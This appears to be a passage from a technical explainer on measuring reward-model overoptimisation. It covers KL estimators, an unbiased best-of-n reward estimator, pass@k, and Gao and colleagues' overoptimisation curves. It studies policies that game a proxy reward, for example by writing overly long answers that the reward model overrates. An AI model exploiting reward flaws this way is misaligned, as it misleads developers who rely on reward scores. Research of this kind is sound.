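The answers must also come from the policy whose KL is being estimated, not from people or the base policy. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a function for estimating KL token by token, scoring tokens from any other source still gives a nonnegative divergence, but it estimates neither KL[π, π₀] nor its reverse.

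### Reducing the noise

The plain average is unbiased but noisy. Both single answers and averages of small samples can give negative values, although the KL itself can't be negative. Schulman's widely used blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020) compared the plain average with two alternatives, testing all three on pairs of normal distributions with known KLs of 0.005 and 0.5 nats. In the table, r = π₀(y)/π(y) for an answer y sampled from π, and the last two columns show the standard deviation of a one-sample estimate as a multiple of the true KL.

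| Estimator | One-sample value | Unbiased? | Can be negative? | Spread at 0.005 nats | Spread at 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| k1 | −log r | yes | yes | 20 | 2 |
| k2 | ½(log r)² | no | no | 1.42 | 1.73 |
| k3 | (r − 1) − log r | yes | no | 1.42 | 1.7 |

k2 is nearly right when the two distributions are close, with a bias of 0.2% at 0.005 nats, but the bias reaches 25% at 0.5 nats. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports the practical consequence. With few samples, the squared estimate k2 has a smaller total error than k1, but with many samples its error stops shrinking because the bias remains.

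k3 adds r − 1 to k1. The average of r over answers from π is 1, so the addition doesn't change the mean, and it tends to be positive when k1 is negative, which cancels some of the noise. Schulman concluded that k3 seemed strictly better than k2.

His tests stopped at half a nat, but studies of overoptimisation often deal with policies several nats away. If we move his two normal distributions apart until the KL is 8 nats, a single k1 value has a standard deviation of 4 nats, and a single k3 value has one of about 3,000. The mean of r is still 1, but almost all of it comes from very rare draws with enormous r, which a sample of ordinary size misses. The term r − 1 then averages close to −1 instead of 0, and k3 comes out nearly a nat too low.

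Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found something similar with real models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and estimated its KL from the original model on 512 prompts, with 4,000 samples per prompt. The plain average gave 6.76 nats, while the k3 estimate gave 6.28, with a standard deviation about 16 times as large. They attribute the lower k3 estimate to numerical instability in computing the ratio, and its larger standard deviation to occasional negative reviews, which the original model was far more likely to write than the fine-tuned one.

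That test applied k3 to whole answers. Shah and colleagues describe the more common practice in RL, which is to compute k3 for each token and add the results. The total is unbiased because the KL of an answer is the sum of the expected KLs of its tokens. Each token's ratio is usually much closer to 1 than the ratio for a whole answer, so token-level k3 should make the problem less severe. However, a single token can still produce a huge value if the base policy gives it far more probability than the trained policy does.

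### Using the whole next-token distribution

Amini and colleagues proposed a better way to reduce the noise. At each position in a sampled answer, k1 uses only the token that the policy chose. But the models have already computed probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, so the KL between their next-token distributions can be calculated exactly. The new estimator adds up these exact KLs along the sampled answer. The estimate still depends on which answer the policy samples, but it no longer has the extra noise that comes from using only one token at each position.

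This is Rao–Blackwellization, a standard statistical technique that replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known. The estimator is unbiased and never negative, and Amini and colleagues prove that its variance is no higher than that of k1. On the film-review model, it gave the same 6.76 nats and cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 with one sample per prompt. This halves the variance, which is about the same effect as doubling the number of samples. The estimator adds little to the computation needed to run the models, but storing both models' probabilities for the full vocabulary at every position takes a lot of memory.

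For a single point on a reward–KL curve, the improvement is modest, since k1 can match it with twice as many samples. It matters more during training, where the optimiser uses a noisy KL estimate at every step. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each estimator, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and identified the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL. Of these, 76% were trained with the new estimator, rising to 95% among those below 5 nats. The choice of estimator in training can therefore change the RL curve, so a comparison with best-of-n partly reflects how well the RL run was set up.

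An unbiased estimate of the KL also doesn't guarantee that training penalises the KL correctly, because training follows the penalty's gradient, which is how the penalty changes as the model's weights change. Shah and colleagues analysed the effect of putting k1 or k3 either in the reward or directly in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. When the samples come from the current policy, only k1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient. With k1 in the loss, the gradient averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. Putting k3 in the loss, as the popular algorithm GRPO does, gives a biased gradient.

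They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Using k1 in the loss made training unstable at several penalty strengths, and using k3 in the reward led to collapse. Using k3 in the loss was stable despite its bias, but the unbiased setup produced models that did better on both mathematics and science questions. These faults affect which policy training produces, but a researcher can still measure the final policy's KL without bias by sampling new answers from it and averaging their log ratios.

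## How can one pool of samples give the reward at every n without bias?

Plotting a reward–KL curve requires the expected true reward of best-of-n as well as its KL divergence. The standard way to estimate the reward comes from an appendix to the WebGPT paper by Nakano and colleagues. A researcher draws one pool of N answers per prompt, records a proxy reward and a true reward for each answer, and uses the pool to estimate the expected true reward for every n from 1 to N.

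### Averaging over every subset

An unbiased alternative is to run best-of-n many times on fresh answers and average the true rewards of the winners, but Nakano and colleagues call this very wasteful. Each run uses n answers to produce one number, and the answers drawn for one value of n are not reused for others. Running best-of-n once for every n from 1 to 64 takes 2,080 answers per prompt.

Any n answers from a pool of N form a batch on which best-of-n could have run, so the pool contains C(N, n) possible batches, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N. The subset-average estimator is the average true reward of the winners of all these batches.

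Nobody has to list the batches, of which there are about 10^102 for N = 1,000 and n = 64. Sort the pool from the lowest proxy reward to the highest. Answer i wins a batch if it belongs to the batch and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. That happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) batches, so

estimate = the sum over i from n to N of [C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n)] × R(i),

where R(i) is the true reward of answer i. The lowest n − 1 answers get no weight, because any batch of size n that contains one of them also contains something better. The weights add up to 1 because every batch has exactly one winner.

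Suppose a pool has four answers with true rewards of 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, listed from lowest to highest proxy reward. The reward model ranks the first three correctly but badly overrates the last. For n = 2 there are six pairs, and the answer with the higher proxy reward wins each one. The second answer wins one pair, the third wins two and the fourth wins three, so the average true reward of the winners is (0.6 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3)/6 = 0.55, which is the estimate for n = 2.

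| Place in proxy order | True reward | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 (highest) | 0.3 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Estimate** | | **0.475** | **0.55** | **0.45** | **0.30** |

Using the KL formula, we can plot these four estimates on a reward–KL curve at 0, 0.19, 0.43 and 0.64 nats. The curve rises and then falls, but a single overrated answer causes the whole fall. One pool of four samples is therefore weak evidence of overoptimisation.

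In code, the binomial coefficients soon become too large to store. For N = 8,192 and n = 4,096, C(N, n) has more than 2,400 digits. It is easier to start from the top answer, whose weight is always n/N, and work down the ranking, multiplying the weight of answer i by (i − n)/(i − 1) to get the weight of answer i − 1. The top weight is n times its value in a plain average, and n is also the most by which best-of-n can multiply any answer's probability. In a large pool, the other weights, also taken relative to a plain average, approach the density ratio n·u^(n−1).

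### Why the estimate is unbiased

If we choose n of the N answers in the pool by their position in the order the model wrote them, before looking at any score, they are n independent draws from the base policy. For n = 3, we might choose the 3rd, 8th and 11th answers. The expected true reward of the highest-scoring answer in this batch is therefore the expected true reward of best-of-n. The same holds for each of the C(N, n) possible batches. By the linearity of expectation, the average over all batches also has this expected value, even though the batches overlap and their results depend on one another. The overlap affects the variance of the estimate but does not bias it.

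*OrderGrad* (2026), a paper on RL objectives built from ranked rewards, reaches the same result by picking one batch at random. A random batch, chosen without regard to the rewards, behaves like n fresh draws. Averaging over that random choice while holding the pool fixed gives the estimator. Statisticians call such averages U-statistics, and *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) traces their theory to papers from the 1940s.

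The proof doesn't assume any particular relationship between the proxy and true rewards. R(i) can be any number attached to an answer, so the same pool can also give the average length of the selected answers at each n. Repeated answers don't bias the estimate either, although they make the value from the KL formula too high.

The proof requires the answers to be independent draws from one policy. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) introduces PlanSearch, a search method whose samples within a run are not independent. Its appendix says that the equivalent estimator for code may therefore be slightly biased, but that this is unlikely to matter much in practice. Removing duplicates from the pool or discarding the weakest answers also breaks the assumption. So does filling half the pool from one model and half from another, because a single-policy pool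 would not have that fixed mixture.

The pool must also contain at least n samples. With a pass/fail reward, best-of-n succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − w)^n, a polynomial of degree n in the base success rate w. The expected value of any estimator based on a pool of N samples is a polynomial in w of degree at most N, so no estimator is unbiased for every w when n exceeds N.

### Why not resample the pool?

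A common shortcut is to draw n answers from the pool with replacement, keep the winner and repeat. On average, this gives answer i the weight (i/N)^n − ((i − 1)/N)^n. For N = n = 4, the top answer gets 1 − (3/4)^4 = 0.68 instead of 1. Its true reward is 0.3, so the estimate for the example above is 0.47 instead of 0.30, which hides most of the fall in true reward.

Drawing the same answer twice adds no new candidate, so resampling with replacement in effect measures best-of-n at a smaller n. For example, four draws from a pool of four give four different answers only 9% of the time. The estimate for n = 4 therefore mixes the results for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, with most of the weight on 2 and 3. As a result, resampling underestimates a reward that is still rising with n and can overestimate one that is already falling, which hides overoptimisation.

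Researchers faced the same choice when estimating how good a model would be after tuning it n times, given the scores of a larger number of training runs. An early proposal used the with-replacement weights. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimator is biased and derived an unbiased one, which uses the subset weights above.

There is still a case for using the biased estimator. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, simulated sets of 30 scores and found that the unbiased estimator varied more, especially at large n. The with-replacement estimator had a lower mean squared error. They also ran 100 tuning trials for each of two text classifiers, one better than the other, and repeatedly drew sets of 15 to 30 trials. On these sets, the unbiased estimator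 ranked the worse classifier higher more often than the biased estimators did. They recommended the with-replacement weights.

That advice suits someone with a single small set of scores, but a reward–KL curve averages over many prompts. Averaging reduces random error but not bias. Suppose a model solves each of 164 problems with probability 0.1, and a researcher estimates the success rate of best-of-10 from ten answers per problem. The true rate is 65%, but an estimator that draws from those answers with replacement gives 49% on average. On any one problem, this biased estimator has a smaller typical error than the unbiased one, 0.41 against 0.48. When the estimates are averaged over all 164 problems, its typical error is 0.16, against 0.04 for the unbiased estimator.

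(With a much larger pool, the choice matters less. When Dodge's team drew the curves from all 100 trials, the estimators gave very similar results.)

### The same estimator in code generation

In programming, the usual measure of repeated sampling is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes a set of unit tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, estimated it by generating N = 200 programs per problem, counting the number c that passed, and calculating

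pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k).

The fraction is the share of size-k subsets that contain no passing program. The pass@k estimator is the subset-average estimator with k in place of n and a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The same reward both selects the answer and judges it. Sorting puts the N − c failures first, and a failure is selected only from subsets made up entirely of failures, so the passing programs have the rest of the weight. Chen and colleagues also describe pass@k as best-of-k with an oracle that has knowledge of the unit tests.

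Their appendix also examines the alternative 1 − (1 − p̂)^k, where p̂ is the share of programs in the pool that pass. This is the with-replacement estimate again, and it is too low on average. The underestimate shrinks as the pool grows, but it does not disappear even when the pool is more than five times as large as k. A laboratory could therefore appear to have a better model merely because it generated more programs.

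In pass@k, the proxy and the true reward are the same, so the score can never fall as k increases and cannot show overoptimisation. The Codex results show what happens without an oracle to select the answer. A version of Codex fine-tuned on correct standalone functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the unit tests chose the program, but only 44.5% when the program with the highest average log-probability per token was chosen. Most of the potential gain was lost because log-probability often ranked a wrong program above a correct one.

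The Codex team tuned the sampling temperature separately for different values of k. For a model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100, since a larger set of samples benefits more from variety. The temperature has to stay fixed for a reward–KL curve, because it is part of the base policy.

### How precise is the estimate?

At n = N there is only one subset, so the estimate for each prompt is the true reward of its top-ranked answer. At smaller n, the weight is spread over more answers. For a pool of 1,024 and n = 64, the top 16 answers have about 65% of the weight.

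A 1948 theorem by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding limits the variance of the subset average to n/N times the variance of a single best-of-n result. The estimate is therefore at least as precise as one from splitting the pool into N/n separate batches, and one pool of 64 is at least as good as the 2,080 fresh answers mentioned earlier. If the true reward varies at random among the highly ranked answers, the subset average for N = 1,024 and n = 64 is about as precise as the average of 30 independent true scores, compared with 16 for separate batches. The advantage is smaller if the proxy ranks the best answers correctly.

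For a fixed pool size, the estimated reward is usually noisiest at the largest values of n, which is also where overoptimisation would appear. A reliable value at n = 1,000 requires a pool several times that size, or many prompts.

The curve can be smooth even when the estimates are imprecise, because estimates at nearby values of n share most of their error. Those for n = 60 and n = 64, for example, come from the same answers with nearly the same weights. If one overrated answer happens to rank first in the pool, it lowers the whole right-hand side of the curve.

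The error bars should come from the variation between prompts. As Shah and Li explain, the answers within one pool cannot count as independent repetitions, so a study with 100 prompts and 1,000 answers each has 100 independent units, not 100,000. The researcher calculates one estimate per prompt, takes the standard deviation of these estimates, and divides it by the square root of the number of prompts. The result includes both the differences between prompts and the random variation from sampling each pool. Drawing more answers per prompt reduces only the sampling variation, so beyond some point adding prompts shrinks the error bars more than enlarging the pools.

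A comparison of two reward models, or of best-of-16 with best-of-64, should apply the same calculation to the difference on each prompt. Some prompts have higher rewards whatever the method, and subtracting removes that variation.

### Ties and noisy scores

If several answers share a proxy score, their weights have to be averaged before multiplying by the true rewards. If the last two answers in the four-answer example tied, best-of-4 would pick each of them half the time and earn 0.6 on average. A program that only sorts the list would report either 0.3 or 0.9, depending on which answer it put last. Breaking ties this way only adds noise if the answers are still in the order the model wrote them, but it adds bias if someone has already sorted the file by length or correctness.

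A different problem arises when the scorer is random, as when a language model judge gives the same answer a different mark each time. The winner is then chosen partly by luck, so using the same mark to estimate its true reward overstates its quality. Shah and Li simulated this with eight candidates with true qualities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a judge whose marks had a standard deviation of 0.6. Reusing the selecting marks gave a typical error of 0.85 with four marks per candidate and 0.83 with eight, so collecting more marks barely helped. Selecting with one mark and evaluating with the others, in rotation, reduced the error to 0.24 with four marks and 0.14 with eight.

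They also proved that this separation is unavoidable. With K scores per candidate and no further assumptions about the judge, an unbiased estimate exists for a policy that selects using the average of fewer than K scores, but not for one that uses all K. Scoring the winner one extra time solves the problem. Most reward models give an answer the same score every time, so this problem mainly affects evaluations with a judge whose scores vary randomly.

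### Why the highest point is too high

Each estimate on the curve is unbiased for an n fixed in advance, but the highest estimate is biased upward because noise helps decide which point is highest. If best-of-16 and best-of-64 both have an expected true reward of 0.50, and the two estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the higher estimate averages 0.53. Sharing a pool correlates the errors, which reduces this bias. With a correlation of 0.9, the higher estimate averages 0.51.

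*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives a short proof that the maximum of several independent estimates with the same distribution has a higher expected value than any one of them whenever there is any noise. The paper is about public chatbot rankings, where a developer who tests several versions and publishes the best score benefits from the same effect.

The bias also exaggerates the fall after the peak. Even if the real curve is flat, the highest estimate will on average be above the last one, and a reader could mistake the difference for overoptimisation. Noise tends to increase with n, so false peaks are more likely at large n.

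*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) notes that for most problems of interest, no estimator of the highest of several expected values is unbiased in general, so a better formula won't remove the bias. The practical remedy is to choose n on one set of prompts and report its reward on another. A textbook, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), makes the general point that once a test set has helped to choose the winner, an unbiased estimate needs fresh data.

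The reward on the second set of prompts is an unbiased estimate of the reward at the chosen n. It tends to be slightly below the true peak, since the first set may have led to the wrong n, but it is the relevant number for someone who has to deploy a particular n. Papers often skip this second measurement. For instance, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) applies the estimator to pools of 8,192 answers and reports the observed peak, which tends to be a little too high.

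### What stands in for the true reward

The estimator needs a true reward for every answer with nonzero weight, and collecting that many human judgements is too expensive. Nakano and colleagues instead used a second reward model, the validation model, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on a separate part of their human comparisons. The original reward model chose the answers and the validation model scored them.

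A reward model learns accidental patterns in its training set, such as an odd feature that the labellers happened to prefer in a few answers. A second model trained on separate comparisons is less likely to have learned the same patterns, so its scores can reveal some of the answers that the first model overrates.

The team compared best-of-n answers with ordinary ones for n up to 64 and found that the validation model predicted human preference well over that range. They therefore used its scores in place of human judgements to study how to divide compute between larger models and more samples. A moderate amount of best-of-n sampling was generally an efficient use of compute. The efficient combinations included best-of-4 for a model with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 for one with 13 billion and best-of-64 for one with 175 billion.

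The validation model was expected to overestimate human preference for large enough n, because it too would eventually be overoptimised. Best-of-n doesn't use the validation scores to select answers, but the two reward models can still share errors because both were trained on the same kind of comparisons. If both score long answers too highly, selecting with one also raises the score from the other, so part of the error appears as an improvement in the validation score. As n grows, selection favours answers with larger errors, so the overestimate grows.

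Shah and Li simulated the effect of shared errors on evaluation. They used separate marks for selection and evaluation, but the errors in each candidate's marks were correlated. Each winner was selected from four candidates whose real quality lay between 0 and 1. The evaluation overstated the winners' quality by 0.06 when the correlation was 0.1, by 0.18 when it was 0.4, and by 0.31 when it was 0.8. The data were synthetic, so the figures don't carry over to WebGPT, where nobody has reported the correlation.

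The subset-average estimator is unbiased for whatever score the researcher supplies as the true reward. If that score comes from a validation model, a larger pool makes the estimate more precise but cannot close the gap between the validation score and human preference. The check up to n = 64 covers only the first 3.2 nats, and the WebGPT team found the validation model a good predictor only when they were not using RL against a reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold reward model defines the true reward, so this gap does not arise, but the gold model may still differ from human judgement.

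## What happened when best-of-n and RL optimised the same reward model?

In their 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues treated one reward model's scores as the true reward. This let them score as many answers as they needed, keep optimising with best-of-n and RL past the point where the true reward peaks, and fit a curve to each method's results.

### A reward model in place of people

The experiment used the setting of InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 models to follow written instructions. The prompts covered many kinds of language tasks. The base policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters (6 billion in some runs) that OpenAI had already fine-tuned on answers written by people.

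InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model became the gold reward model. The team took pairs of answers to the same prompt and always marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. This gave them 100,000 comparisons. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these and kept the other 10,000 for testing. The proxies learned only which answer had won, never the gold scores themselves. (Two even smaller proxies hardly beat chance, so the team excluded them.)

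The team then optimised each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO, and scored the resulting answers with the gold reward model. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one experiment that tested its effect. For best-of-n, the team calculated the KL with the formula and the rewards with the subset-average estimator.

To make the scores comparable, the team shifted them so that the base policy averaged zero, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the base policy's average.

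One prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado full of sharp debris and had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge answer's. Gold scores fluctuate like this on single prompts, and the trend is clear only in the average over many prompts.

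### The two curves

Gao and colleagues wrote the gold reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. They found that these forms fitted well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The numbers α and β come from fitting the data, and they differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises and β how strongly the curve bends down. (This β has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty, which goes by the same letter.)

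The square root makes the early part of the curve nearly straight. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 4 is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.24 above it. These values are 1.29 and 1.33 times d, so the proxy score rises almost in proportion to d. The gold reward can't rise much faster in a simple model where it is normally distributed, because Aouad and colleagues proved that no policy in that model can gain more than √2 × d standard deviations.

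The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The curve is symmetric about its peak, so the gold reward returns to the base policy's level at d = α/β, where the KL is four times its value at the peak.

The paper shows its fitted coefficients only in charts, so this example uses invented values. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, with a value of 1. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n ≈ 147.

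| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward in the example |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is broad. Any n from about 30 to 1,000 gives a gold reward within 5% of the maximum, so a developer loses little by choosing a somewhat wrong n, but a researcher needs precise measurements to locate the peak.

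For RL, the slope is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β × d. With invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.24, the gold reward peaks at 1.08 when d = 4.48, a KL of 20 nats. After the peak, it falls more slowly than for best-of-n. It returns to the base policy's level only at d = e^(α/β), where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, or 148 nats in this example.

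The RL form can't be right close to the base policy, because −log d grows without limit as d approaches zero, giving the curve an infinite initial slope. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the initial slope equal to α, but this extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power law, d(α − βd^γ), which has one more parameter to fit. The best fits had small values of γ, where the power law is almost the same as the logarithmic form. With γ = 1, the power law is the best-of-n form, so the two curves belong to one family and differ in how quickly the penalty term grows with d.

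### How well did the forms hold up?

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then predicted their new results well when they ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. On the scale that the formula uses, this extended the range by about 30%, from d = 2.4 to d = 3.2. The result is good evidence for the shape of the curve just beyond the fitted range, but little evidence for its shape at 20 or 50 nats.

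The evidence for the RL form is weaker because Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing all the data, according to the 2023 conference version of their paper. They then fitted α and β to the low-KL part of each run and checked the predictions on the rest. This tests the coefficients, but it isn't an independent test of the form, because they had already seen the data being predicted when they chose it.

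Later data suggest that the two shapes can be hard to tell apart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. The RL form fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. But a quadratic in d, the best-of-n shape, fitted about as well as the RL form.

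Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. For best-of-n, the proxy score is nearly linear in d, but it bends slightly, and a straight line fitted poorly. The gold-score forms, fitted with a much smaller β, predicted proxy scores that were too low at higher KLs. The formulas can therefore predict the gold reward at a given KL, but not how far the proxy will overstate it.

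### Best-of-n and RL compared

RL used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward. Its gold reward also peaked at a higher KL and then fell more slowly as KL increased.

So which method looks better depends on the KL at which we compare them. With the invented coefficients above, best-of-n has a gold reward of 1.00 at 4 nats, against 0.87 for RL. At 9 nats RL is ahead, with 1.01 against 0.75, because best-of-n is already well past its peak.

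Best-of-n and RL accumulate KL differently. In best-of-n, KL grows only as roughly log n. In RL, every update starts from the policy that the previous update produced. Without a penalty, KL grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Some of this movement away from the initial policy may not affect the reward at all. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL works well for comparing runs of one method but not for comparing the amount of optimisation across methods.

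Best-of-n and RL looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, which both methods try to raise. The relationship between proxy gains and true gains may therefore depend more on the reward model than on the method used to optimise it.

At first, RL had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward than best-of-n, so it needed a bigger proxy gain to reach the same gold reward. Later, it peaked at a higher gold reward. A best-of-n curve can thus give a rough idea of how RL will perform with the same reward model, but it would underestimate RL's peak gold reward.

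### A larger reward model or more data

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues measured this with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons for every proxy. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For RL, they could use the same α for every proxy, and only β changed. These trends made it possible to predict the peak gold reward for a proxy of a given size.

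Predictions of the RL peak are sensitive to small errors in α and β, however, because its position depends exponentially on α/β. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.24 to 0.22 moves the peak from 20 to 32 nats and raises its height by 15%. In the best-of-n example, the same percentage change in β moves the peak only from 4 to 4.8 nats and raises its height by 9%.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size hardly did better than guessing. Larger proxies generally improved faster beyond this point, but they didn't reach it with substantially less data. The team noted that this contradicted other results inside OpenAI and might be peculiar to their setup.

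Training the reward model on more data helped much more than training it for longer on the same data. Random guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693, where lower is better. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same number of training steps as those four passes, brought it to 0.655. Gold scores also improved substantially with four times as much data, but not with four passes over the same data.

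Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whether the loss came from a larger model or from more data. They found only weak evidence for this. The coefficients also varied less cleanly with the amount of data than with proxy size, and the team offered no formula. Aouad and colleagues later found that the peak gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

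### A larger policy

Gao and colleagues optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. The gold rewards of the two policies peaked at almost the same KL, although a more capable policy might be expected to find a reward model's flaws sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same for both. The team saw similar results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

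With best-of-n, policies that peak at the same KL also peak at the same n, because the formula relating KL to n doesn't depend on the policy. A developer who finds the best n with a small policy might therefore be able to use it with a larger one. But two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the team said other trends might appear with more sizes.

### The KL penalty acted like early stopping

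To test whether a KL penalty reduces overoptimisation, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using penalties of different strengths. The curves of gold reward against KL overlapped. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, but its gold reward there was the same as that of an unpenalised run passing through that KL. Stopping an unpenalised run earlier could therefore have given the same gold reward.

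At the same KL, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised ones, so their gap between proxy and gold reward was larger. For this reason, the team left the penalty out of all its other RL experiments.

Under the team's forum post, a reader pointed out that penalised and early-stopped policies must differ, even though their gold reward model scores are alike. Gao and colleagues replied that they had no good explanation, but guessed that the policies differ because a penalised run takes many more steps to reach the same KL. They were also less confident in the similarity of the scores than in their other results. They had seen it in other environments too, but had some evidence that it would not hold with other training settings.

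PPO's clipping rule makes the KL from the base policy grow much more slowly, even without an explicit KL penalty. Gao and colleagues did not know why clipping seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty.

Sources still disagree about whether the KL penalty helps. According to the RLHF Book, a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL, though training may need more steps to reach that KL. Gao and colleagues found that a higher penalty did not improve gold reward at a given KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward grew.

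More recent experiments with KL penalties had mixed results. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the gold reward rose consistently only near the base policy under KL penalties of various strengths. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a notable improvement from weakening the penalty in stages during training instead of keeping it fixed, so the penalty's timing may matter as well as its strength.

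*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested five penalty strengths in online DPO, a training method that uses preferences between newly generated answers. The weakest penalty gave the highest peak gold rating, 1,122 Elo points at a logged KL of 0.887. The strongest penalty peaked at 357 points, at a KL of 0.061. The same pattern would appear if the penalty merely acted like early stopping and the strongly penalised runs stopped before the gold reward could peak. The experiment shows that a strong penalty can stop training too soon, but it doesn't show whether the penalty changes the gold reward available at a given KL.

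### Why does the true reward fall?

Gao and colleagues discussed their results using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy of Goodhart effects, which are ways that optimising a proxy can go wrong. The simplest of its four categories is regressional Goodhart, which comes from noise.

Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward X plus independent noise Z. The answers with the highest proxy scores are then partly good and partly lucky. If X and Z both follow normal distributions with an average of zero, an answer with proxy score s has an expected true reward of

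s × Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the signal and the noise have the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average. More noise makes this fraction smaller but never zero or negative, so selecting for higher proxy scores would always raise the expected true reward. The gold reward fell in the experiment, so normally distributed noise can't be the whole explanation.

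*Whether or Where?* (2026) explains this more generally for best-of-n. The expected true reward at every n depends on the reward model only through the average true reward at each quantile of the proxy score. A larger n can therefore lower the expected true reward only if this average falls somewhere as the proxy score rises.

For example, suppose the top 1% of answers by proxy score have an average true reward of 0.5, the next 9% have 1, and the rest have 0. As n grows, best-of-n first avoids the bottom 90% more often, and its expected true reward rises to 0.83 at n = 32. With more samples, it picks from the overrated top 1% more often, and the true reward falls towards 0.5. Higher proxy scores still predict better answers over most of the range, so a test on ordinary pairs of answers could easily miss the problem.

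Gao and colleagues expected extremal Goodhart to cause most of the decline. As optimisation proceeds, the policy's answers become less like those in the reward model's training data, and the link between proxy and true reward weakens. For example, a learned preference for length stops helping once answers are too long. In other experiments, the team had seen optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

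On this account, noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, so it affects the coefficient α. Failures outside the training distribution bend the curve down, so they mostly determine β. The steady fall in β with larger proxies would then mean that larger reward models are more robust to unfamiliar answers.

The 2025 study of behaviour-supported regularisation used a method meant to keep the policy within the range of answers where the reward model can make valid predictions. With this method, the gold reward did not decline even at KLs larger than those at which it had declined under a KL penalty. This is some evidence that leaving that range does more harm than distance from the base policy as such.

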